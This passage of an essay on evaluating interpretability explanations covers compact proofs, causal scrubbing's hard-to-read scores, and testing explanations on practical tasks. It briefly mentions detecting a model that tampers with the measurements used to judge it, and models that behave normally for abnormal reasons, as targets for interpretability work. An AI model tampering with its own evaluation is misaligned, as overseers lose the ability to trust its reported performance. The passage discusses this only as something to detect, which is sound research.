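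A weak guarantee therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. The explanation of these models seems largely right, yet it still loses about 30 points in the third row. A strong guarantee isn't enough either, because trying every input gives the best guarantee without any understanding of the model. A researcher has to consider the guarantee together with the length of the proof. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, recommend compact proofs for this reason, since they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. Researchers can also apply them to explanations found by any method.

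Writing the proof can be informative even if the guarantee is disappointing, as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found with the networks that multiply permutations. But a proof of accuracy doesn't have to follow the steps the network takes. If a researcher checks one block of a network by trying all of its inputs, the proof is equally good whether the block runs quicksort or mergesort.

### Judging an explanation by its use

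A few months after publishing causal scrubbing, Shlegeris wrote in the discussion of Redwood Research's post that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the scores. The method was giving scores like 20 and 50 percent to explanations that researchers had considered good. "I don't really know what those numbers mean," he wrote. He couldn't tell whether the explanations were mostly right, with some minor factors missing, or too incomplete to be useful. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95 percent.

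Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by what people could do with them. A good explanation might help a researcher construct inputs that fool the network, or tell which of two mechanisms the network is using on a given input. Researchers would still use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, but they would judge the project by its success at the practical task. He compared this to how developers train language models to predict text but evaluate them largely on whether they write well.

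In a later review of the work, he still thought causal scrubbing was by far the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers. But he doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a network larger than a toy, or that interpretability research would do so. There is little point in measuring faithfulness if faithful explanations can't be produced, so he advised people who work with a network's internals to test their techniques directly on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements used to judge it. He was glad that Redwood had given up interpretability research, and he thought the poor scores explanations received under causal scrubbing had helped persuade it to.

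A reply to the review agreed that the scores were usually low and that this partly explained why few researchers had adopted the method. But its author had tested explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they scored quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. So a good explanation can score well, at least in very small networks, which makes low scores elsewhere informative.

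Relying on usefulness alone is also a problem, because a false explanation can be useful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the practical outlook but points out that a usefulness benchmark without a control can also produce false positives. For example, Eftekharizadeh's direction fitted to scrambled labels could also change a model's answers.

A practical task also tests an explanation only for the uses that someone has tried. Success is better evidence if the explanation led to a specific prediction that could easily have been wrong, such as the prediction about long nested lists from Gao and colleagues' circuit.

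Automated search is the strongest reason to keep working on faithfulness measures. Redwood Research expects that people may never understand many of the explanations a computer finds, and that other programs will use them instead, for example to detect when a model behaves normally for an abnormal reason. People could not then spot an absurd explanation by reading it, as they can with the hash-guessing game. Redwood hopes for a checking method that remains trustworthy even when a powerful search optimizes explanations to pass it, but says that adversarial validation is not yet that method.
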